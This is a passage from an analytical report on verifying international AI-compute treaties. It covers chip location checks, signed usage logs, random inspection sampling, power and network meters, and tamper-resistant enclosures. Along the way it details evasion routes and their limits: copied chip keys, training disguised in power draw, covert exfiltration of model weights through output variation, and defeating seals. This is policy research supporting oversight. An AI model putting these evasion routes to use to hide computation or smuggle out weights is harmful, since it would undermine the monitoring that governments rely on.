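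The ten million scenarios are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are different settings of one model and share its assumptions about smugglers. The ranking is also based on value for money. A treaty that keeps a rival from building a dangerous system might be worth far more than its inspections cost, so the parties could reasonably pay for the method that is harder to fool, even if it finds fewer chips per dollar.

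### What a valid reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply shows the verifier that something able to use the chip's key was near the landmark at that moment, but concluding anything more requires further assumptions.

The most important assumption is that nobody has copied the key and moved the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of by a stored key, and they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This is promising because copying a key would not copy the hardware. But re-identification accuracy measures only how well the method recognises an honest chip, which is easier than resisting an owner who has studied the chip's fingerprint and wants to imitate it.

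Even if no key has been stolen, the landmark may be timing the wrong component. Most AI chips cannot run the location protocol themselves, so an ordinary processor in the server does it for them. The unsigned proposal says this processor must only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed and must have no way to use the chip's key remotely. Otherwise a fast reply would show only where the server's processor is, and the AI chip could be far away. Products that combine both processors in one unit reduce this risk.

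A reply also shows a chip's location at only one moment. If landmarks checked once a month, an owner could use the chip at a secret site for several weeks and bring it back before the next check. Hourly checks would mostly remove that option, because shipping and reinstalling a chip takes much longer than an hour.

Location also doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A treaty that limits training has the same problem at every declared site, because a chip running a forbidden job would respond to its landmarks exactly as an idle one does. Location attestation can support a rule about where chips are allowed to be and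 help inspectors count them, but it cannot enforce a limit on computation.

### Chips that do not answer

A landmark receives nothing from a chip that is in a warehouse, has a broken network connection or is at a secret data centre. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says timing reveals little about chips during shipping and storage. It suggests using timing first to detect anomalies, then following up on them with a video or on-site inspection. Brass and Aarne also treat a chip that stops reporting as a reason to investigate.

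Under a treaty, inspectors could learn more from a chip's failure to answer if the owner had to explain it. Every registered chip would have to answer on a schedule, and the owner would have to declare in advance why any chip would be offline and where it would be stored. Inspectors would then pick some of the offline chips at random, visit their declared locations, and watch someone switch them on. The owner would have to make the declaration before the random draw, or they could fetch a selected chip from a secret site. A chip that the owner could not produce would count as missing, and a broken one would stay on the register until inspectors had seen it.

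Suppose a state has a million registered chips, of which 10,000 are silent, and it has secretly moved 5,000 of the silent ones. If inspectors ask to see ten chips at random from the whole million, they have only a 5% chance of picking at least one missing chip, compared with 99.9% if they pick from the silent chips. In this case, timing makes a handful of inspections far more likely to find a missing chip, which is a better argument for using it in a treaty than its accuracy.

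The advantage shrinks if many compliant chips are also not responding. With 100,000 idle chips in storage, the same 5,000 missing chips would make up less than 5% of those not responding, and inspectors would need about 60 visits for a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. A treaty should therefore keep stocks of unused chips small, or have inspectors seal the storerooms. It also needs to treat blocking landmarks as a violation in itself, because otherwise a state could take thousands of chips offline at once and blame a network fault.

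This scheme would miss two kinds of hidden chip. The first is chips whose keys the state has copied, because the state can answer for them from the declared site and they never show up among the silent chips. The second is chips that were never registered, because the landmarks only check for answers from registered chips. Tavenner reports one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Sales records might show that such chips have no declared site, but chips from a domestic manufacturer could be missing from every record that the other side can check.

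Some proposals would have the chip slow down or shut off when it fails a location check. The unsigned proposal recommends this only after thorough validation, since a false alarm would disable an honest owner's hardware. Rival states have a further reason to refuse, because whoever controlled the landmarks could switch off the other side's data centres by ignoring their replies. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors. Treaty designers would probably do better to send inspectors when a chip stops responding.

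### From demonstration to treaty use

The next milestone after the H100 demonstration is an accuracy trial run by testers with no stake in the product. They could spread several thousand chips across 50 data centres in different countries, give the landmark operator a declared site for each chip, and make some of the declarations false. A reasonable standard is that fewer than one correctly declared chip in 1,000 fails after repeated checks, and that no falsely declared chip passes. This would still allow up to 1,000 false alarms per million chips. For treaty use, some of the false declarations should give a building only 30 km from the chip's real site, because a system that can tell countries apart may not be able to tell neighbouring sites apart.

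A successful trial between countries should not change a forecast much, since the physics is simple and the published accuracy figures already suggest it would work. If nobody has run one by the end of 2028, despite the low cost and the interest in Congress, that would be more informative. A successful trial at 30 km would be stronger evidence, because it would require dealing with the signing delay.

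More than one state has to run the landmarks. If country A controls a landmark in its own data centre, it can under-report the delay to make a distant chip appear nearby. If country B controls it, A may fear that B will invent long delays to justify an accusation. Sheng and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* to stay accurate when some participants are dishonest, but a method that tolerates a dishonest fraction of the landmarks is a poor fit for two rivals who might each own half. It would be simpler for both states to time the same chips and each rely on its own measurements. B's landmark would need a tamper-evident case and some independent check that it was still where B had installed it, since A could otherwise move the landmark and the chips together.

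Allied governments could test such an arrangement first. This would settle practical questions about firewalls, maintenance and conflicting results, but it would be a weak test of security because allies have little reason to attack each other's equipment. The more important milestone would be a pilot in which engineers from rival countries, such as the United States and China, measure the response times of chips in each other's country and agree on which ones have moved. A few hundred older chips would be enough, because the number matters less than whether each side trusts its own results.

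The hardest requirement is a key that survives physical attack, and the year-long attack trial described earlier is the appropriate test. A hardware fingerprint could meet the same standard if it survived a trial in which the attackers were free to study and imitate it. Until some design passes, inspectors would also have to visit a random sample of the chips that answer and check that each reply comes from the key of the chip in the rack.

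## Judging records of how much chips have computed

Usage logging would give inspectors a protected record of how much a chip has computed, along with selected facts about that work. Inspectors can't determine how much a chip has computed from its location alone.

The EU's AI Act already puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part). A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Ansari points out that such rules rely on companies' own figures, and that no jurisdiction he examined has an independent technical way to check them.

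An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them at full speed would pass 10^26 operations in about six days. Real training is slower, but an entire run could still fit into a few weeks missing from a log.

### What the record has to contain

Time is the simplest thing to record. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposed counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can already count them and they are a close proxy for hours of use. Multiplying the number of ticks by the most operations the chip can perform per tick gives an upper bound on its work. This bound is loose if the chip spends much of its time waiting for data, but that would be acceptable for a treaty that set its limits in chip-hours.

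Counting operations is closer to what most proposals would limit, but the parties have to agree on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's older A100 chip has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit format. The same count can therefore represent quite different amounts of useful training, so a log should probably keep a separate total for each format.

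The verifier also needs to know which chip and period each count covers. Each entry can include its start and end times and a fingerprint of the previous entry, and the chip can sign it with its own key. If the owner deletes or edits an old entry, the later fingerprints stop matching. The owner could still delete the newest entries, so the chip should send the verifier its latest fingerprint often, perhaps daily. The running total must also survive a power cut, or the owner could reset it by unplugging the chip.

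None of this requires the verifier to see the work itself. Petrie and colleagues suggest combining the counts from many devices into one claim, for example that a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, while keeping the exact count secret.

### Three designs inside the chip

The cheapest option is to use counters that chips already have. According to Ansari, the H100's performance counters track operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power. A treaty version would need protected firmware to read the counters, prevent anyone from resetting them and sign the totals. Ansari considers this the weakest of the three designs against a determined owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. He would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate.

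*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tests whether timing shifts and memory delays can show how busy a chip is without the manufacturer's counters. They can to some extent, and without trusted firmware, but they provide statistical signs of activity rather than a count of the chip's computations.

The second design began as an off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks among the chip's working circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential step, such as sending data left or right, and has an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number, and an outside authority returns a signed licence for that number. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. The block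 checks licences with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer wires into it, so the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors per block, mostly for a circuit that checks signatures. The cost for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, is then

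10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

The multiplication is easy to check, but it is less clear whether a share of transistors is a good measure of the overhead. Petrie treats it as a share of the chip's area, which is only roughly right because designers can pack memory more tightly than logic. He concedes that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. Ansari repeats the estimate as "less than 1%", but he questions how much security the blocks provide, because they lie exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary. Even if the true area were several times larger, it would probably matter less than the work of redesigning and testing the chip.

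The design also falls short as a usage record, because the authority knows only the most a chip could have computed under the licences it issued, not how much the chip did compute. Petrie mentions a log in which each block signs for the operations it let through, but only as future work.

The design might also reveal other information. If 10,000 blocks each produced a 16-byte random number, the chip would send out 160 kB at every renewal, well above the 10 kB Petrie mentions. Stolen data could easily be hidden in a string of random numbers, and Petrie accepts that this may worry owners, especially those who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet.

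FlexHEG gives the job to a single guarantee processor. In the strongest version, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls an interlock, all data and instructions pass through this processor on their way to and from the AI chip, so the owner has no other way to give the chip work. The guarantee processor can also be small and open to inspection while the AI chip's design stays secret, which would help rival states that don't trust each other's chips.

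But watching the traffic doesn't show how many operations the chip performs. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor has a reliable local count, and suggest that it could come from performance counters, the program code sent to the chip, or power use. So the design that is best in theory may still depend on the counters that Ansari trusts least. As a safeguard, the guarantee processor could recompute a random portion of the chip's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. Recomputing can show that the declared work took place, though not that the chip did nothing else.

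The guarantee processor may have to encrypt everything that passes through it, so its position also affects how much computing power is needed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the broader network, 3% for its fast links to neighbouring chips and 11% for traffic to its own memory. They favour putting the processor on the network card, which a company other than the chipmaker could replace. Data that chips in the same server send each other directly wouldn't pass through a processor there, so it would probably have to log those chips as a group.

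Ansari notes that a single processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but creates a single point of failure, and that published work hasn't settled how much such a processor would slow the chip. He suggests using existing counters for domestic rules now and guarantee processors for treaties later. That seems sensible, but guarantee processors may not be ready for some time. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. That looks out of reach, because nobody had fabricated the design by April 2026.

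### One record for many chips

Thousands of chips contribute to one large model, and adding up their counts can give the wrong total. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result and count to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and sends back its result with a combined count of 3,000. If A adds that to its original 2,000, it gets 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place.

Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each guarantee processor keep a list with a separate count for every chip. The processor attaches the list to any data it sends, and the recipient keeps the higher of the two figures for each chip. In the example, A would receive a list with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, and the total would stay at 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list of a million chips is about 30 MB. This is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training, but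 it would make short messages much longer unless some devices summarised the counts for groups of chips.

An owner could also try to launder operations by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips with fresh counters, and loading the model back in as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processors have to record how much outside data enters. An auditor can then ask where the data came from, or the rules can impose a long delay before anyone uses it. If a treaty allowed 10^26 operations per run and delayed unexplained data by three months, an owner who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs, and the nine delays between them would add 27 months.

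The lists are only useful if each device can verify that they came from other genuine devices. Nvidia's confidential computing, which puts a trusted execution environment on the AI chip, might provide this without new hardware if it covered many chips at once. In April 2025, it didn't. Petrie and Aarne described an early-access version limited to a single server, while Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had suggested the next generation would support jobs on several chips. Ansari repeated the limitation in April 2026 but cited the 2025 work, so this is weak evidence about newer products.

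Judging whether Nvidia's current chips have closed the gap therefore requires its product documentation and independent tests, not these older reports. That evidence would need to show that attestation covers every chip in a job and the links between servers. If protection stopped at the edge of a server or rack, a run on 100,000 chips would be split into many separately protected pieces, and someone would still have to show how they fitted together.

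Even full coverage wouldn't be enough for a treaty. Confidential computing can show which software ran in a protected session, but Petrie and Aarne point out that it doesn't stop the owner from running different software at other times. In 2025, Nvidia also did not claim that the technology could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

### Meters outside the chip

An off-chip device is a separate monitor attached to a chip's network, power or data connections. Inspectors can fit one to hardware already in use. It also suits chips from a manufacturer the verifier doesn't trust, such as Chinese chips under American inspection, because its readings don't pass through circuits or software that the owner controls.

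Every operation uses some energy, so a chip's power use is an obvious thing to measure. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a FlexHEG prototype that took high-resolution power readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record 23.4 hours of an AI chip's supply current while it was idle, training, or running finished models. A program that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. But if the owner secretly ran training while the verifier was recording the permitted work, the program could miss hidden training later.

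*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training in the simulated power use of a whole data centre. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each training step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

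These experiments concern whether training is happening, which is easier to determine than how much computing took place. The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, got much worse results on the harder question. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work a verifier could not rule out from a chip's total energy use.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. On an A100, the researchers measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation, depending mostly on which numbers the chip multiplies. Hidden 8-bit operations can take as little as 0.51 picojoules. An owner can therefore run the declared work with little energy, let the verifier believe it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

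The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the most hidden work the verifier has to allow for is the smaller of

energy limit: 2.14*h* + 0.26

time limit: 2(1 − *h*)

The unit is the number of operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared format. The 2.14 is the difference between 2.19 and 1.10, divided by 0.51, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle. The time limit includes a factor of 2 because an A100 can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits are equal when *h* is 0.42, where both allow 1.16. With only a power meter, the verifier can't rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed by doing declared work the whole time.

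This is a cautious upper limit that a real owner may not be able to reach, but the researchers did construct a schedule that hid at least 0.41. If the verifier can rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose every other restriction the researchers considered, the limit falls to 0.059. For 100,000 A100s over a year, that is about 6 × 10^25 operations, nearly six times the EU's threshold. The measurements came mainly from one chip's built-in energy counter, so external meters and newer chips could give different figures. On this evidence, power meters are good for raising alarms and cross-checking other records, but they are not accurate enough to serve as the record of how much chips have computed.

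Network monitors avoid the energy problem by recording data instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world and fingerprints the contents of all traffic. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, but can later pick any fingerprint and require the owner to produce the data behind it in a secure facility, where both sides can check whether the declared work explains that data. Each side supplies some of the components and monitors the other side's through passive optical splitters, so the design needs no processor that both sides trust.

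This limits hidden computing only indirectly. An owner could still run a forbidden job, but would have trouble getting the trained model out of the building unnoticed. One large loophole is that an AI model's answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons, and the owner can hide data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could leak per token (a word or part of one). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could therefore leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would close most of this loophole, and some developers have already done this under fixed conditions.

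The device exists only as a design and a simulation. The simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Existing equipment can process traffic at the higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. If there is still none by the end of 2027, that would suggest that funders aren't interested more than that the idea doesn't work.

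Monitors closer to the chips would reveal more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that tapping the links of individual chips would be very difficult. Taps between servers are more practical. Even one could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors would have to work from random samples.

### Checking a sample of logs

Shavit's scheme also has inspectors check a random sample of chips, and the sample can be surprisingly small. By the same reasoning as for tampered chips, if a fraction *f* of all chips took part in a hidden run, the chance that *k* randomly chosen logs include at least one of them is

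1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 2% of chips take part and inspectors check 149 logs, the chance that at least one log comes from a participating chip is 1 − 0.98^149, or 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 149 logs are enough for a state with 10,000 chips or ten million. When the fraction taking part, *f*, is small, inspectors need about 3/*f* logs for a 95% chance, or about 3,000 logs if only 0.1% of chips take part.

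A state might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer, for example 0.5% of its chips for a year instead of 2% for three months. A single sample of 149 logs would then have a 53% chance of including a log from one of those chips. If inspectors drew a new sample every quarter, their overall chance of finding one would return to about 95% by the end of the year, but the training might be over by then.

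These figures assume that the logs are accurate, the sample is random and the list of chips is complete. If the owner can alter logs or has copied the chips' keys, inspectors may find nothing however many logs they check. A partial failure is much less serious. If half of the chips in the run have logs that show no sign of it, inspectors need to check 299 logs instead of 149. This could happen in Shavit's scheme without any tampering, because the firmware fingerprints the chip's memory only occasionally and could miss a chip that joined the run briefly.

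Inspectors need to choose logs at random from a list of all chips, even though sampling at only a few data centres would mean less travel. Suppose a state has 50 equally large data centres and the hidden run fills one of them, which is 2% of the state's chips. Inspectors who check 149 logs at three random data centres have only a 6% chance of visiting the right one. If they can't visit every site, they need to have the signed logs sent to them.

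The state also must not be able to predict or influence the draw. Cankaya and colleagues' device includes a coin-flip protocol that could solve this. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the combination determines the result. The owner would have to hand over fingerprints of all the logs before the draw. Otherwise, the owner could wait to see which logs inspectors asked for and falsify only those.

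A sample can't include chips that aren't on the list. If half of the participating chips were unlisted, the chance of success with 149 logs would drop from 95% to about 78%, and if all were unlisted, to zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a form of accounting with the same weakness. A data centre registers what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the owner then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

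Inspectors also need to worry about false alarms. If 1% of honest logs look suspicious by accident, a sample of 149 logs from a fully compliant state has a 78% chance of containing at least one that looks suspicious. To keep this chance below 5%, no more than about one honest log in 2,900 can look suspicious.

### From a working meter to a hostile audit

The first milestone is a working meter on a current chip. Testers can check the meter against matrix multiplications, because they can calculate exactly how many operations each one takes. A reasonable standard is an error below 1% in every number format, even while someone acting as the owner replaces the software, cuts the power and tries to reset the count. The meter also has to be cheap. Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, and 5% if a regulation required it. The H100 already has counters,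 so success would be only modest evidence that a treaty could rely on them. But if no independent tester has confirmed that such a meter works by the end of 2028, forecasters should become much more pessimistic about usage logging.

A cluster-scale trial, such as the three-month test proposed earlier, would be more informative. The testers should publish how often they missed hidden work and how often they suspected honest work. Over three months, 5,000 chips with weekly logs would produce about 65,000 logs, enough to tell whether false alarms are rarer than one in 2,900. The testers should also report whether the meters consistently read too low. Random errors mostly cancel out across many chips, but a consistent 1% undercount does not. In a state with five million H100-equivalents, it would miss the work of 50,000 H100s.

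The last milestone is a log that an unfriendly verifier has audited. Engineers from one rival state would receive logs from a data centre in the other, choose a sample by a joint draw and rerun some of the declared work. Before the audit, the owner would plant false entries and give the verifier an encrypted list of them, then hand over the key once the audit was finished. The log would pass if the verifier found the planted entries without flagging true ones, and if the owner's engineers, who would watch everything that left the building, agreed that the verifier had learned only what the treaty allowed.

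## Judging tamper-resistant enclosures

A location check or a usage log is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it, and under a treaty the inspected state controls the building where that key is kept. Unlike most security equipment, an enclosure for treaty verification has to protect the chip from its owner, who can buy spare units to practise on, cut the power whenever it helps, and spend months on an attack in a private laboratory.

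Chipmakers designed today's security features mainly to keep cloud customers who share hardware from interfering with each other, which is easier than protecting a chip from its owner. Ansari quotes RAND's 2024 working paper, which found that the features of the H100, a GPU (the most common type of AI chip), "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Protecting the chip from its owner would also require a physical barrier.

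A tamper-evident barrier leaves traces an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive one reacts to the attack, for example by erasing the chip's keys. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what a state has already done, because a state that wants to look compliant has to worry about the next inspection. But traces don't deter a state that has decided to leave the treaty openly and wants to keep using its chips. To prevent that use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can defeat the tamper response.

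Inspectors can also find traces of tampering too late. If they visit once a year, a state could open its chips just after one visit and finish a training run lasting several weeks well before the next.

### The layers of an enclosure

FlexHEG would place the AI chip, its memory and a security processor inside one enclosure. The enclosure's outer wall would contain a fine conductor running back and forth across its whole surface. Circuits inside would continuously measure the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or bends the conductor. Another option is to fill the enclosure with radio waves and watch for changes in how they reflect. Petrie and Aarne note that the testers of one such prototype tried only metal probes, so it may not detect glass or plastic ones.

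The enclosure has to cover every side of the chip. High-performance chips usually sit face down, with bare silicon on top, and silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, an attacker can thin this silicon and watch through it as the transistors switch, or fire a laser to cause errors, without touching the metal shields on the other side. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD reported that a researcher had used optical probing to recover part of the protected configuration of one of its older chips. It said those chips were never meant to resist that kind of access and suggested that customers at high risk consider tamper-responsive enclosures.

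Sensors behind the wall detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltage or temperature, and rapid temperature changes. Temperature matters partly because chilled memory can hold data for a while after it loses power. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable them all by cutting one wire.

A battery keeps the sensors running when the chip is unplugged. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the enclosure treat a loss of battery power as an attack. An attacker then gains nothing by removing the battery, but a battery that goes flat in a warehouse could ruin a good chip.

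The mildest response to tampering is to erase the keys, so that the chip can no longer sign statements or decrypt stored data. Petrie and Aarne would also have each chip send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors would know to investigate any chip that stopped sending it.

A stronger response is to destroy the chip's ability to compute. The chipmaker could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through its circuits. An antifuse is a tiny component that starts out disconnected and becomes permanently connected when it receives a high voltage. If the sensors detect an attack, nearby capacitors supply that voltage, and circuits such as multipliers stop working. The 2024 report leaves open whether an automated ion-beam machine could repair the circuits quickly.

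Antifuses require a new chip design. Engineers could disable existing chips by adding capacitors that send a damaging voltage through critical components, or a reactive material that burns the chip's surface. The burn damage would be hard to mistake for a harmless fault, but the reactive material complicates manufacturing and could be a safety hazard.

Any of these responses would be dangerous if someone could trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the tamper-detection system to be self-contained and separate from the security processor, so that a software attack can't disable a whole data centre.

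Inspectors also need to know that they are looking at the original enclosure and not a good copy. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, can help by measuring small random differences from manufacturing and turning them into a secret key. Most PUFs use differences inside a chip, but an enclosure's mesh has them too. If an attacker drills through the mesh, its electrical properties change and the device can no longer produce the right key.

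A PUF enclosure doesn't need a battery, because the key exists only while the device is reading it. But Petrie and Aarne think producing the key could take seconds, whereas sensors can respond in about a millisecond. An attacker might also read the key from the chip's wiring while the device is using it, unless the wiring can't be reached without destroying the mesh.

A PUF is also a poor way to disable a chip. The chip would have to depend on something encrypted with the PUF's key, such as its firmware, and a state that obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware could load it onto all its chips. A single disloyal employee at the chipmaker could supply that copy. So PUFs are better suited to preventing false attestations than to preventing forbidden computing.

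The last layer is inspection. Inspectors can compare an enclosure's marks and electrical properties with measurements from the factory, and cut open a random sample of enclosures to look for damage that isn't visible from the outside. Both states should hold copies of the factory measurements, because whoever held the only copy could alter it to hide an attack or invent one.

### Protected devices already in service

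Banks already use tamper-responsive devices, called hardware security modules, to hold the keys that protect payments. The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. At level 4, the highest, the protective envelope must detect penetration from any direction and erase the module's secrets. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM module.

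This record is encouraging but limited. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders have trouble studying them, and an intelligence agency that broke into a module would probably not announce it. The makers' secrecy would also be hard to keep under a treaty, because both states would need to inspect the design. If a module is secure partly because attackers don't know how it works, disclosing the design will make it less secure.

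In 2024, Petrie and colleagues said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but they still couldn't estimate the cost of breaking each additional device. That cost largely determines whether a state could hide a large training run.

Nuclear inspectors use simpler equipment. They put seals on containers and equipment and return later to check whether anyone has broken or replaced them, while cameras watch in between. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could adopt both fairly easily, and most already have cameras. They cite reports that people can defeat some Cold War seals, but they expect that defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips would be difficult to hide.

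The difficulty depends on the time per seal. Suppose a technician needs an hour to open a seal and restore it convincingly. If each of 100,000 chips had its own seal, the job would take 50 people about a year, which a state could easily afford. If each rack of 72 chips had one seal, one person could do it in less than a year. Detecting tampering would then depend mostly on the cameras, so inspectors would need to know that the owner couldn't interrupt or fake the recordings.

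### Heat, cables and repairs

The meshes, sensors and key erasure in the hardware security modules that banks use could all be useful for AI chips. The main obstacle is heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W, and every part of the enclosure's wall has to either carry heat or let coolant through.

Petrie and colleagues calculated what would happen if a 700 W chip with an area of 820 mm² were cooled through 2 cm of solid copper:

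temperature difference = heat × thickness ÷ (area × conductivity) = 700 × 0.02 ÷ (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 42 °C

If the outside of the copper stayed at 20 °C, the chip would reach 62 °C, which is acceptable. But a sensing mesh also needs electrical insulation, and ordinary epoxy conducts heat about 2,000 times worse than copper. A 0.1 mm layer of epoxy in the same place would add more than 400 °C. A wall between the chip and its cooler therefore has to be extremely thin or use materials that conduct heat unusually well.

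The alternative is to put the cooler inside the wall. Air could pass through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for instruments, while a radio sensor checks that nobody has altered the foam. Liquid could flow through protected pipes, or it could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, which would avoid an open channel to the chip. But a pump or a leak inside the sealed loop would be much harder to repair.

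Heat also makes the sensors less reliable. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so warming the mesh by 40 °C raises its resistance by about 16%. The device has to correct for this and still detect the smaller change caused by a careful attack. This is much easier with a bank module, because it gives off far less heat than a chip that switches between idling and training.

Cables are becoming less of a problem for enclosures. An AI chip needs many fast connections to its neighbours, and encryption can protect the data that travels through them beyond the barrier around the chip. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. Such encryption makes small enclosures more practical, but it doesn't protect the keys inside the chips from someone who opens them.

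Repairs are a bigger problem than the nuclear comparison suggests, because AI chips often fail, while a sealed container of nuclear material can sit untouched for a long time. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, and suggest including spare chips. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a sealed rack would need about 88 chips to have 72 still working after four years. That is 23% more than an ordinary rack, far above the 5% that owners might accept even under regulation. If only 1% failed each year, about 75 chips would be enough. Spares suit racks like Nvidia's, where chips connect through central switches, but work less well in the grids that link Google's chips, where one failure disrupts the routes around it.

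### What exists for AI servers

As of November 2026, no public test results appear to exist for an enclosure that protects a high-end AI server from its owner while the server runs at full load. The 2024 FlexHEG report described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The builders never intended it to meet all the security requirements. It could help engineers find problems with connections and software, but it provides little evidence about whether an enclosure would withstand attacks by a state laboratory.

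Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and that very strong physical protection could take several years. They expected the first systems to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the system might erase its memory and the program that starts the chip.

Their roadmap therefore begins with a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could fit to existing data centres within one to three years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2–10 person-years, as part of a FlexHEG programme costing $10–100 million. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the reports, but grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 fell well short of the programme's estimated cost. The lack of a tested enclosure is probably due more to this small effort than to any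 fundamental barrier, but it is still a problem for anyone who needs one soon.

Some companies are developing related technology. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab use confidential computing to produce signed records of how developers trained a model, though these depend on the chip's existing physical security. The Dutch start-up Fortaegis raised $50 million for chips that derive their cryptographic keys from manufacturing differences, according to IO+'s *Startup Fortaegis raises $50M for chip security* (2026), and plans commercial production in 2027. That is about 12 times the FlexHEG grants of 2024, but it funds better keys rather than a tamper-resistant enclosure for an AI server.

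The closest commercial product is AMD's tamper-resistant Versal line, adaptive chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after buying them. AMD bonds a sensor-filled piece of silicon across the entire back of the main chip, which won't start if someone damages or removes that piece. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists defence, data-centre networking and financial firms among the intended customers. TechRadar reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027, and that AMD says tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof.

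Versal chips use far less power than a large AI chip, but the design is relevant because it protects the side where an AI chip's cooler would go. Silicon conducts heat more than a third as well as copper, so a silicon shield may suit a hot chip much better than a mesh in epoxy. AMD also sells each model without the shield but with the same computing resources, so independent testers could measure how the shield affects heat, price and reliability. A similar shield on one of AMD's or Nvidia's data-centre GPUs would be much stronger evidence for treaty use than further sales to defence companies.

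### A chip, a server or a room

Designers also have to choose how much equipment to put behind one barrier. The table compares the main options.

| Barrier around | Cost and readiness | A false alarm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | The chipmaker has to redesign the chip or its packaging, and cooling is hardest | Affects one chip | Replace the chip and its enclosure together |
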